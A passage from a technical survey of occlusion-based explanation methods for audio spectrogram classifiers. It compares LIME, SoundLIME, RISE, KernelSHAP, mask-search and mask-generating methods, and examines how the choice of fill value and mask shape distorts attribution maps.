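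They found that the formula for turning outputs into scores, which usually gives a method its name, made little difference. With a grid of 49 cells and one score per cell, four common formulas scored between 14.6% and 15.8%. Replacing the grid with about 49 SLIC segments raised this range to 17.1% to 18.0%. Smoothing, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the scores of nearby segments instead of one score for a whole segment, added about 2 points for the grid and less than 1 for the SLIC segments. Some of this gain may be an artefact of the measure, because pixels with equal scores are removed in an arbitrary order and smoothing breaks the ties.

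Hiding thousands of random combinations of segments, instead of one segment at a time, made an even larger difference, raising the average from 13.3% to about 25%. Pihlgren and Främling kept the number of segments close to 49, so their results concern shape and smoothing rather than size. They still give good reason to distrust any comparison of two named methods that also use different segments.

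SLIC segments can trace each harmonic closely, but they do not join the separate harmonics of a note, so hiding one segment leaves the others visible. This weakness matters more for sound than for photographs. If the pitch is known, a user can instead hide narrow stripes at all the harmonics at once and leave the bands between them intact.

### Checking a map at several sizes

No single window size suits every sound, so it makes sense to compute the map at several sizes. The following procedure uses YAMNet's array as an example.

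1. Fix the target score and the fill, and change only the window. Use logits where possible.
2. Choose at least three sizes that differ by a factor of two or more, for example 4 by 4, 12 by 12 and 32 by 32 bins. Set the stride to a quarter of the window's width and height so that the overlap stays the same. Add one set of full-height slices and one of full-width bands.
3. Compare where the peaks lie, not how high they are, because larger windows hide more and tend to cause larger drops. A peak that stays in place at several sizes is the best candidate for a local cue.
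4. If a region matters only under large windows, pick two likely cues inside it, such as two harmonics. Measure the drops from hiding the first (d_a), the second (d_b) and both (d_ab), and compute I = d_ab − d_a − d_b. For the three classifiers in the table of cues, I is 1 when either cue is enough, −1 when both are necessary and 0 when they simply add up.
5. If a peak appears only under small windows, look at the individual drops before averaging. A large window may also cover evidence against the class, which cancels the effect, or the small peak may be a reaction to the window's edges.
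6. Place windows of the same size and shape over parts of the clip that should not matter. If these cause similar drops, the peaks may have little to do with the sound beneath them.
7. Report every size in milliseconds and hertz, and show all the maps.

Step 1 is better done with logits because probabilities can make independent cues look redundant. Suppose a sigmoid classifier gives a logit of 6, and each of two cues contributes 4 to it. Hiding either cue lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.88, and hiding both lowers it to 0.12. I is then about 0.64 when computed from probabilities, as if each cue could largely replace the other, instead of the correct value of 0 computed from logits.

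Step 7 guards against choosing the window size that gives the most pleasing map. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to what they expect, and may reject a map that better reflects the network's behaviour.

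## What is gained by hiding many regions at once?

Hiding one region at a time misses evidence that has a backup elsewhere in the sound, such as a second harmonic that is enough by itself for the classification. A mask that hides several separate regions can remove a cue and its backup together. The user rarely knows which regions back each other up, so most methods hide random combinations and estimate how much each region contributed.

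Suppose a spectrogram has M segments, predefined regions that a mask hides or keeps as a whole. A mask z is a list of M numbers, where zᵢ is 1 if segment i stays and 0 if the fill replaces it, and f(z) is the resulting target score. The classifier is additive over the segments if

f(z) = b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_M·z_M

so that each segment contributes a fixed amount whatever else is audible. Backup cues break this rule, because the contribution of one depends on whether the other is present.

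### LIME and SoundLIME

LIME fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier on masked versions of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and photographs:

1. Divide the input into M segments.
2. Choose at random how many segments to keep, then which ones. Repeat this to get N masks.
3. Write the fill into the hidden segments and run the classifier on each masked input to get f(z).
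4. Give each mask the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Find the linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ that minimises Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², summed over the masks.

The coefficient φᵢ is the score of segment i. To keep the explanation short, LIME can first select the K most useful segments and fit only those.

LIME assumes that the classifier is roughly additive near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, and they suggest measuring how well the surrogate g predicts the classifier f on the masks. They also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no choice of segments can explain. The audio equivalent might be a classifier that responds to the reverberation of a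 whole recording.

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon apply the method to sound in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (2017). Their version, SoundLIME, divides a clip into time slices, frequency components or rectangles. They used time slices to examine two simple singing-voice detectors, a decision tree with 71.4% accuracy and a random forest (a vote among 64 trees) with 76.3%. They divided each one-second clip into ten 100 ms slices, and SoundLIME used 1,000 masks to pick the three most influential slices.

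Two of the clips had singing in only four of the ten slices. SoundLIME picked six slices for the decision tree, and two of them contained singing, about what random picks would give. Five of the six slices it picked for the random forest contained singing. Yet the tree had given the two clips probabilities of 0.80 and 0.92 for singing. After listening to other clips, the researchers suspected that the tree was reacting to the onsets of instruments. This is a good use of the method, although two clips is a small sample and 1,000 masks may not have been enough for stable picks.

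### RISE

RISE needs neither fixed segments nor a surrogate. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, compute a map for a photograph as follows:

1. Make a small grid, 7 by 7 in their experiments, and set each cell to 1 with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid with smooth interpolation, shift it by a random distance and crop it to the size of the input.
3. Multiply the input by this mask, run the classifier and record the score.
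4. Repeat with N masks, and average the masks with their scores as weights.

The score of pixel or bin i is

S(i) = (1/(N·p)) · Σₙ f(x ⊙ mₙ) · mₙ(i)

where mₙ is the nth mask and ⊙ means multiplication bin by bin. The small grid serves two purposes. Hiding pixels independently can produce erratic outputs, and it also creates far more combinations than anyone could sample. Since 0 is not silence on a log-mel spectrogram, a user has to change step 3 there to write a suitable fill.

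If the masks contain only zeros and ones, S(i) estimates the average score over masks that keep bin i, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. This average exists for any classifier, so RISE does not assume additivity. For an additive classifier with one contribution cᵢ per cell, and ignoring the interpolation and shifts, it equals

S(i) = (b + p·Σⱼ cⱼ) + (1 − p)·cᵢ

The first part is the same for every cell, so the ranking is correct, but an irrelevant cell gets a score well above zero if the average output is high. A cell that counts against the class usually gets a low positive score instead of a negative one. Subtracting the average output over all masks from each score restores the sign.

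The large constant also makes the map noisy. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a bin, which is 2,000 for 4,000 masks of zeros and ones. The actual count typically differs from this by about 32, which changes the bin's score by 1.6%, an error unrelated to the sound. Dividing by the actual count removes this error, but not the rest of the sampling noise.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with LIME and a sliding window on photographs. They deleted pixels in order of importance and averaged the class probability that remained, so a lower score is better. On the ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and the sliding window 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 masks, LIME used 1,000 and the sliding window had 441 positions, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of hiding regions together from the benefit of more runs.

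### KernelSHAP and Shapley values

KernelSHAP fits the same linear surrogate as LIME but derives its weights from a rule for sharing credit. Imagine starting with every segment hidden and revealing them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of segment i is the average change in the score when segment i appears, taken over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

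Here S runs over every set of segments that excludes i, |S| is the number of segments in it, and f(S) is the score when only those segments are visible. Computing this directly requires all 2^M masks. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted linear regression gives the same values if a mask that keeps k of the M segments has the weight

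π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k segments. In practice the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier with every segment visible and with every segment hidden.
2. Sample other masks and run the classifier on each.
3. Fit g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ with these weights, requiring g to match both outputs from step 1 exactly.

The requirement in step 3 replaces the infinite weights that the formula gives to those two masks. It also makes the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the original and fully hidden spectrograms, which neither LIME nor RISE guarantees. If a program draws masks in proportion to π(z), it must not apply π(z) again in the fit. The package *shapr* (2025) samples this way and corrects the weights for masks it draws repeatedly.

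Shapley values divide the joint effect of several segments equally among those segments, so the scores are additive even if the classifier is not. The scores also depend on the fill, since f(S) is the classifier's response to a mixture of sound and fill.

With ten segments, the three methods weight a single mask as follows. In the LIME column, σ = 0.25 and D is the cosine distance between the mask and a list of ten ones.

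| Segments kept | LIME | RISE | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | exact match required |
| 9 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.1 |

LIME therefore describes the classifier's behavior near the complete clip, while KernelSHAP gives equal weight to adding the first segment to silence and removing one from the full sound. In KernelSHAP, the 252 masks that keep five segments still have a combined weight of 0.36, compared with 1 for the ten masks that keep one. RISE weights all masks equally, but with p = 0.5 most of them hide about half of the input.

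These differences matter because partly hidden sounds can produce unexpected outputs. García-Peguinho and colleagues applied 9,600 masks to each of 1,100 clips, using an Audio Spectrogram Transformer and two convolutional networks. They treated the logits of all 527 classes as a point in space and drew a line from the output for a fully hidden clip to the output for the original. Between 41% and 77% of the movement caused by partial masks was at right angles to this line. For the convolutional networks, it was largest when about half of the clip was visible, which is where RISE samples most heavily. LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP cannot detect this movement because they track only one class. The result shows that a classifier's output for a half-hidden clip is often not just a weaker version of its output for the original, though this does not prove that the three methods' maps are wrong for the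 class they track.

### What happens to backup cues

The two-cue classifiers from the discussion of window size show what these methods gain by hiding many regions at once. Each outputs 1 when cues a and b are both present. The LIME column uses weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for masks that hide neither, one or both cues. The RISE column gives the score of a minus the average output over all masks.

| Output f | Drop when only a is hidden | LIME | RISE | Shapley value |
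|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b), either cue is enough | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ab, both cues are necessary | 1 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (a + b)/2, each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

RISE and KernelSHAP find the backup cues that single occlusion misses. LIME with steep weights loses most of this benefit because it gives almost no weight to the mask that hides both cues. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) similarly reports that LIME's weights and the Shapley weights distribute non-linear effects quite differently.

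However, RISE and KernelSHAP each give the cues the same scores for all three classifiers, so their maps cannot show whether a cue is a backup, is necessary or contributes independently. The classifier's outputs for the individual masks contain this information, but the method loses it by reducing them to one score per cue. A user who wants to know how cues interact should keep those outputs.

### Fifty thousand samples of 1,024 masks

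Because the masks are random, the explanation can differ from run to run. In the 2017 SoundLIME paper, a small test on 80 excerpts suggested that 5,000 samples gave stable results for a neural singing-voice detector. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on a retrained version of the detector, using 400 excerpts from one music collection and 500 from another.

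They divided each 1.6-second excerpt into ten time slices, ran SoundLIME five times and counted how many different slices appeared in the top three across the runs. The count ranges from 3, for perfect agreement, to 10 at worst. They concluded that SoundLIME needed at least 50,000 samples. Even then, the median count on the first collection was 4, so in a typical excerpt the five runs still disagreed about one slice.

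Ten slices allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different masks, so a sample of 50,000 repeats each one about 49 times on average. The classifier returns the same output whenever a mask is repeated, so the repetitions add no information about the sound, but they do change how much each mask counts in the fit. If all masks are equally likely, a sample of 5,000 contains each one about five times, typically give or take two, and misses about eight masks. With 50,000 samples, the count for each mask typically varies by about seven. The larger sample gives a more stable fit mostly because the counts vary less relative to their average.

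Running each mask exactly once would have these effects:

- The classifier would need 1,024 runs instead of 50,000, about 49 times fewer. (A program that stores the output for each mask would save nearly as much while still sampling.)
- Five repetitions would give identical scores, and the count would be 3 for every excerpt, provided that the classifier is deterministic and the software breaks ties consistently.
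- KernelSHAP's weights would give exact Shapley values for the chosen fill. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that sampling only some of the masks introduces both bias and variance.
- The 1,024 outputs would include everything needed to calculate the interaction between each of the 45 pairs of slices.

To reproduce the result that LIME's random sampling converges to, the user has to multiply each mask's weight by the probability of drawing that mask. LIME's original rule chooses the number of kept segments first, so it draws any particular mask that keeps nine segments much more often than one that keeps five.

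Enumerating every mask removes only the sampling error. The surrogate would still be linear, and the top slices would still depend on the fill, as Mishra and colleagues also found. Some disagreement between runs may also come from slices that matter almost equally. Enumeration would rank these slices the same way every time, which would hide how close their scores are, so it is better to report all ten scores than only the top three slices. Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 segments allow over a million masks.

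*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) still uses short time slices. Its system masks 100 ms segments with zeros or noise, keeps only the moments that score above the 90th percentile and silences the rest. Six language models that accept audio then describe what remains, and another language model summarises the descriptions for 30 clips of each class. This can expose a shortcut that recurs across a dataset, but the language models never receive a cue that the masking step misses.

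### Hiding instruments, and explaining transcripts

Hiding a time slice or rectangle removes every sound inside it. *audioLIME* (2020) instead uses software that separates a recording into its sources and applies LIME by switching the sources on and off. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) lists bass, drums, guitar, piano and strings among the sources, plus a remainder. Hiding the piano removes all its harmonics at once and leaves a guitar that shares the same bins, which no mask over bins can do. Because every clip has the same list of sources, a user can also count how often the drums matter across a collection.

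The method depends on the separation software. If some of the piano leaks into the guitar track, the method attributes the effect of that piano sound to the guitar. A recording of one person speaking has no separate sources to switch on and off. But researchers still use the method. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect disease from the sounds of poultry, uses audioLIME as a baseline, along with CoughLIME, a variant that hides spectrogram regions to explain predictions from coughs.

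SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues for speech transcription and translation, also hides random combinations of segments. It measures the impact r of each mask by how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), since these models choose among thousands of tokens. The score of a bin is then the average impact of the masks that hid it:

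S = Σₙ rₙ(1 − mₙ) / Σₙ (1 − mₙ)

RISE averages the model's score over the masks that keep a bin, so its scores are high when the kept parts are sufficient for the prediction, whereas SPES scores are high when hiding parts of the input changes the output. SPES measures this change with a divergence, which is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it. SPES also measures the influence of earlier words by setting their internal representations to zero, which requires access to the model's internals.

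### Searching for one good mask

Instead of averaging over thousands of random masks, a program can search for a single informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every part of a photograph a value mᵢ between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (fully visible). Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

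minimise λ·Σᵢ(1 − mᵢ) + f(x, m)

The number λ sets the price of hiding more. Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough by itself:

minimise λ·Σᵢmᵢ − f(x, m)

Together, the deletion and preservation games can distinguish classifiers that Shapley values cannot. When λ is small and either cue is enough on its own, deletion must hide both cues, while preservation keeps only one. If both cues are necessary, deletion hides only one and preservation keeps both.

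Fong and Vedaldi solve these problems with 300 steps of gradient descent, each of which adjusts every mᵢ in the direction that improves the objective. They call the method model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of network. But it needs the gradient of the score, so it is not model-agnostic in the stricter sense that ordinary occlusion is.

The search can also find flaws in the classifier instead of evidence in the picture. In one example, the mask put sharp artificial patterns in the sky and left the object, a pole, in place. Fong and Vedaldi reduce this risk by blurring regions instead of filling them with a constant colour, shifting the mask slightly at random, optimising a coarse mask and penalising abrupt changes in it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids using λ to balance area against score. It fixes the visible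 area, finds the best smooth mask of that size and then looks for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score.

### Training a network to produce masks

The search has to start again for every input. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, avoid this with L-MAC, which trains a second network, called a decoder, to produce the mask directly:

1. Freeze the trained classifier, run it on a clip and note the predicted class y.
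2. Feed the outputs of its four deepest layers to the decoder, which produces a mask M for the clip's STFT magnitudes X.
3. Convert the kept part, M ⊙ X, and the removed part, (1 − M) ⊙ X, into the classifier's usual input, and run the classifier on each.
4. Adjust the decoder to reduce the loss

L = λ_in·[−log p_y(M ⊙ X)] − λ_out·[−log p_y((1 − M) ⊙ X)] + R(M)

Here p_y is the probability of class y, and R penalises large masks. The first term rewards a kept part that the classifier still recognises, and the second rewards a removed part that it does not. After training on many clips, the decoder needs only one run to produce a mask for a new clip. L-MAC applies the mask to the STFT rather than the mel bands, so it can combine the result with the original phase and play it as sound.

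L-MAC is not model-agnostic, because it needs gradients through the classifier during training and the outputs of the classifier's internal layers each time it runs. Each new classifier also needs a new decoder. Fucci and colleagues warn that the quality of such explanations depends on what the second network can learn, and that patterns in its training data can bias it. L-MAC's successor, *LMAC-TD* (2024), produces the waveform directly with a network designed for source separation to improve sound quality. It is another baseline in *AGRI-Fidelity*.

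An earlier method shows why the training objective matters. In *What are You Listening to?* (2018), Mishra, Sturm and Dixon trained a network to reconstruct the spectrogram from a singing-voice detector's last hidden layer, then kept the bins where the reconstruction was strongest. Keeping about 45% of the bins left the detector's answer unchanged for roughly 80% of the excerpts. But masking every bin also left the answer unchanged for about 40% of excerpts, because the detector has only two possible answers. The network was trained to reconstruct the input and was not rewarded for preserving the classifier's decision, as it would be under L-MAC's loss.

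### Sufficient parts of a sound

It is possible to search for a sufficient part of a sound without gradients. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, present FreqReX, which works on the Fourier transform of a whole clip. They define a sufficient set as a minimal set of frequencies that gets the original class by itself. A set is also necessary if removing it from the original clip changes the class, and complete if it also reproduces the original score. The search proceeds in four steps:

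1. Divide the frequencies into groups, run the classifier on different combinations, and subdivide the groups that matter.
2. Give each frequency an approximate responsibility of 1/|S|, where S is a smallest sufficient set that contains it. Repeat the division until these scores settle.
3. Add frequencies to an empty signal, starting with the most responsible, until the original class returns.
4. Continue until the set is also necessary, and then until the score matches the original to two decimal places.

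Adding sound can make a classifier switch to another class and then back, so the procedure requires it to keep predicting the original class for five steps, with at least half of the original score. The procedure uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Because it tests regions in combination and checks whether the class stays the same, it does not assume that their individual effects add up.

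Kelly and Chockler tested five music-genre classifiers on 30-second clips with about 240,000 frequencies each. Depending on the classifier, an average of 0.11% to 2.22% of the frequencies was enough to produce the label "classical", compared with 10.5% to 40.4% for "rock". When they added together all the sufficient signals for classical, three of the classifiers still labeled the result "classical", although it did not sound like music of any particular genre. A sufficient set of frequencies can therefore show how little a classifier requires, but it does not show when the evidence occurred, because each frequency runs through the entire clip.

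In a follow-up paper, *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, Kelly and Chockler (2026) explain that a sound probably has several sufficient sets and that finding a truly minimal one is computationally intractable. They also tested the sufficient signals from one classifier on others trained for the same task. For music genres, the other classifiers gave the same answer only about 26% of the time.

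## What should replace the hidden part of a spectrogram?

A classifier needs a number in every bin of its input, so a user can only overwrite part of a spectrogram, not remove it. The output therefore depends on the fill as well as on the missing sound. If overwriting a bark lowers the logit for "dog bark" by 2, some of the drop may come from losing the bark and some from the fill, and the user cannot tell from the total how much each contributed. Cutting out a time slice and joining the ends does not avoid the problem, because it shortens the clip and shifts every later sound.

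### Three meanings of zero

The 0 that many occlusion programs write by default means different things at different stages of processing.

| Where the user writes 0 | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| STFT | silence, which is −6.9 in YAMNet's array |
| YAMNet's log-mel array | the value for a magnitude of about 1, roughly 60 dB above the silent floor |
| log-mel array standardised to a mean of 0 | average energy |

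On a quiet clip, writing 0 into YAMNet's array inserts a burst of sound across every band under the window. In their 2020 study of a singing-voice detector, Mishra and colleagues likewise warn that zero may suit pixel values between 0 and 255 but can make the quiet parts of a log-mel spectrogram louder. Zero has a different meaning in *SpecAugment* (2019), which describes a way of training networks on partly masked spectrograms. Its arrays have a mean of zero, so its zeros stand for the average.

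A fill value copied from one classifier can also be wrong for another. VGGish, an older audio network with the same 96 by 64 input as YAMNet, adds 0.01 before the logarithm instead of YAMNet's 0.001 (TensorFlow, 2017), so silence in its array is −4.6. Filling that array with YAMNet's −6.9 would insert a value lower than any recording could produce. If the array is standardised, the user has to shift and scale the silent value in the same way as the rest of the data.

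### Before or after the mel step

A user who controls the whole pipeline can write the fill into the STFT or into the finished log-mel array. Silence written into the STFT passes through the same steps as a recording, so every bin gets a value that the pipeline can produce. But mel bands overlap, and if they are evenly spaced triangles, almost every frequency contributes to two of them. Silencing all the frequencies of one band therefore also weakens the bands above and below. Overwriting the band in the finished array doesn't change its neighbours, so a tone that falls between two bands still shows in the other. The overlap matters most for windows only a few bands tall.

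The order of the steps matters more for averages. Suppose a band is silent for 90% of a clip and has a magnitude of 1 for the rest. The average magnitude is 0.1, which becomes −2.3 in YAMNet's array. Averaging the log values instead gives −6.2, which is almost silence. Either fill could be called "the mean", but the first adds a tone about 40 dB louder than the second.

Two other steps can spread the effect of a mask beyond the masked region. Some pipelines rescale each clip by its own average, so a fill applied before that step also changes the visible bins. If the classifier accepts only a waveform, it computes a new spectrogram from the edited sound, and analysis windows that straddle the edge of the masked region contain both fill and original sound.

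### What each fill can miss

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) discusses this choice for integrated gradients, a gradient-based method that compares an input with a reference input. In its example of a model that reads a patient's blood sugar, a value of 0 does not mean the measurement is missing, because a blood sugar of 0 would be fatal. The paper also shows that a black reference image gives black pixels no importance, even when the object is black.

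If the bins under a window already hold the fill value, overwriting them changes nothing, so the drop in the classifier's score is exactly 0. Filling with silence therefore cannot show that a classifier relies on the pause between two knocks.

Mean fills have a different weakness, which depends on the kind of mean. A global mean replaces every hidden bin with the average over the whole array, which flattens all structure in the window. A per-frequency mean replaces each hidden bin with the average at that frequency over the length of the clip. If a motor hums steadily at 120 Hz, the average at that frequency equals its value in every frame, so the fill puts the hum back. In machine monitoring, this would be a serious error, because the map would show the hum as irrelevant even if the classifier used nothing else.

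Noise has no steady tones or clear onsets, but it resembles rain, static and applause. A single random draw can also happen to match the sound it replaces. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over several draws, which for occlusion requires running the classifier several times at each window position.

Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this favours fine detail, since regions that resemble their surroundings hardly change. On a spectrogram, blurring along the time axis flattens a click but leaves a steady whistle almost untouched, while blurring along the frequency axis does the opposite.

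A user can also fill the window with pieces of training clips, which are realistic but add their own sounds. Sturmfels and colleagues compare several such options but do not say which is best.

Other fills use the values around the window. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) draw random values from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of nearby patches, then average the network's outputs. They tested this in a faster version of their method, which replaces the extra runs with a linear approximation. Averaging then leaves only the mean of the random draws, so the test compares a local average with a uniform value. With the local average, the map's peak fell on the person performing the action 76% of the time instead of 55% for one video network, and 79% instead of 61% for another.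 The closer agreement with where a person would look is encouraging, but it does not prove that the networks relied on those places.

### Letting a model fill the gap

A generative model can fill the gap by continuing the surrounding sound, leaving no obvious hole. This is called audio inpainting. Time slices are the natural windows to start with, because they are easier to inpaint with existing methods. *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026), like several earlier papers, deals with whole missing columns of the spectrogram, although it describes the extension to other shapes as straightforward.

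However, a realistic fill can defeat the purpose of occlusion. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If part of the snow is hidden, a generator fills the gap with more snow, which restores the evidence. It also fills the gap with snow when the dog is hidden, which adds evidence. Similarly, a generator asked to fill one second of a running engine will probably continue the engine sound. The classifier's output will then stay the same, and the map will mark that second as unimportant.

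That result is correct as a measure of what this second adds to the rest of the clip, but misleading about whether the classifier uses the engine. The choice between silence and generated sound therefore depends on which of these the user wants to know.

Generating several versions helps to show how much depends on the generator's guess. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, treat a recording with a missing interval as compatible with many complete recordings. If x is the incomplete recording, z a possible complete one and y the class, then

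p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z)

The formula was designed to decide when a model should ask for more information, but it also describes an occlusion score. The user generates several completions of the missing interval, runs the classifier on each and averages the probabilities. If the predictions differ widely, the content of that interval could have changed the answer. The weights p(z | x) come from the generator, so its biases affect the explanation.

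### When the fill becomes the evidence

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how badly a fill can distort an image classifier's predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs and ran ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on the results. Depending on which squares were black, it labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. When they hid half of each photograph at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". Even with only a quarter hidden, most predictions had little to do with the picture.

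The choice of fill affects the attribution maps. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed barely more than random maps would.

Transformers can avoid fills because they take a sequence of patches as input and can run on a shorter one. When Jain and colleagues removed the hidden patches from the sequence, the network often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. Without a fill, the LIME maps no longer depended on the choice of colour.

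Hiding a region by dropping patches would be harder on an Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), whose patches overlap by 6 bins. Away from the edges, dropping one patch of 16 by 16 bins fully removes only its central 4 by 4 bins, because the rest also appear in neighbouring patches. To hide a region fully, the user has to drop every patch that touches it, which also removes some of the sound around it. The user also needs access to the network's internal sequence, so the method is no longer model-agnostic.

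Another remedy is to train the network on masked inputs. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the squares removed, it handled black squares much better, and LIME's maps became clearly better than random ones. But retraining produces a different network, whose maps do not necessarily explain the original.

Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that needs no retraining. They tested 11 fills on photographs, measuring how far the logits fell, as a sign of how much information was removed, and how far the altered picture lay from its nearest training example in the network's internal representation. The fills that removed more information also moved the pictures farther from the training examples. For most of the fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the picture contained only the fill.

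Their own solution is to search for an image that makes the network's final feature vector zero, so that each logit equals its learned bias. This fill balanced the two measures better than the others did, but the search needs gradients and must be repeated for each network.

### Testing fills on known vocals

Mishra and colleagues also ran SoundLIME on their singing-voice detector with five different fills, again recording the top three of ten segments. The fills were:

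- zero
- the lowest value in the dataset
- the lowest value in the excerpt
- the average value in the excerpt
- Gaussian noise, standardised for each frequency band

They first compared all five fills on eight excerpts, half divided by time and half by frequency. In seven, no segment was in the top three for every fill. The two lowest-value fills agreed most, sharing an average of 1.9 of their top three segments, followed by zero and the excerpt's average, which shared 1.6. Zero and noise shared only 0.6, less than the 0.9 expected from two random selections. Eight excerpts are too few for exact comparisons, but in tests on 1,800 more, the average again agreed best with zero, and noise often shared no segments with zero. Zero and the average may agree because the detector's input is normalised, which puts 0 near the average of the training data.

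Sampling error does not explain most of these differences. Mishra and colleagues used 70,000 masks for each explanation, and repeated runs gave fairly stable results for every fill except the lowest value in the dataset, which they left out of the later tests.

Disagreement alone does not show which fill is best, so they built excerpts with singing at known positions. They made 2,000 of these from 50 songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks, dividing each instrumental excerpt into ten time segments and replacing three random segments with the vocals from the same moments. They kept the 656 excerpts that the detector recognised as containing singing, then counted how many of the three vocal segments SoundLIME found.

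| Fill | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random picks, for comparison | 0.8% | 18.3% |

Filling the hidden part with the average works clearly best when SoundLIME has to find all three segments. When two are enough, the average, zero and noise are nearly tied, and only the lowest value does worse. All four do far better than chance. These results justify trying the average on this detector, though they are only weak evidence for preferring it everywhere.

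Mishra and colleagues caution that the explanations would be less accurate if the detector's predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar excerpts. They had not trained the detector on these songs, and in its training data singing usually came with instruments, whereas the inserted segments contained only vocals.

The test also measures whether SoundLIME finds the singing, which is not quite the same as finding what the detector used. The detector estimates whether there is singing in the central frame of the excerpt, using the rest as context. If it used two vocal segments near the centre but not a third near the edge, a faithful map would leave out the third, and this would appear as a failure in the "all three" column.

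### What a classifier hears in the fill

García-Peguinho and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested what a classifier predicts when its input contains only the fill. They used 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 AudioSet classes. They tested AST and two versions of PANNs, a family of convolutional audio networks, that differed only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment's masks. They wrote three fills into the STFT: silence, each frequency's average magnitude over the clip, and noise scaled to that average.

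With the whole clip hidden, the most common top class and its mean probability were as follows.

| Network | Silence | Average of each frequency | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, trained with masks | Silence, 0.61 | Mains hum, 0.69 | White noise, 0.47 |
| PANNs, trained without masks | Silence, 0.33 | Buzzer, 0.22 | White noise, 0.34 |
| PANNs, trained with masks | Music, 0.19 | Sine wave, 0.51 | Static, 0.23 |

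Most of these predictions make sense, because averaging a sound over time turns it into a set of steady tones, which resemble electrical hum. AST's top class was "Mains hum" for 857 of the 1,100 clips, including most recordings of frying food and drum kits. The results for PANNs without masks were more varied, and "Buzzer" was the top class for only 273 clips.

García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that none of the fills is neutral. By their standard, a neutral fill would give every class a probability of 0.5. That seems too strict, because most of the 527 classes are absent from any given clip, so a sensible guess without information would be low for nearly all of them. The table still supports their conclusion, because a probability of 0.69 for mains hum does not suggest missing information.

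The risk is greatest when the fill resembles the target. If the target is "Rain", covering rain with noise may leave the score almost unchanged, and covering a voice with noise may raise it.

### Movement that a single-class map does not show

For partly hidden clips, García-Peguinho and colleagues measured how far the output strays from the line between the fully hidden and the original outputs. Let v_full, v_fill and v_mask be the lists of all 527 logits for the original, the fully hidden and a partly hidden clip. The line has the direction d = v_full − v_fill, and the partly hidden clip lies Δv = v_mask − v_fill from its starting point. The on-axis part is the progress along the line:

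τ = (Δv · d) / |d|²

It is 0 for the fully hidden clip and 1 for the original. The off-axis part is the distance from the line, |Δv − τd|, and the off-axis share is

|Δv − τd| / |Δv|

This share averaged 41% to 53% for AST and 67% to 77% for the two versions of PANNs, depending on the fill. The on-axis and off-axis shares do not add up to 100% because they are ratios of lengths at right angles.

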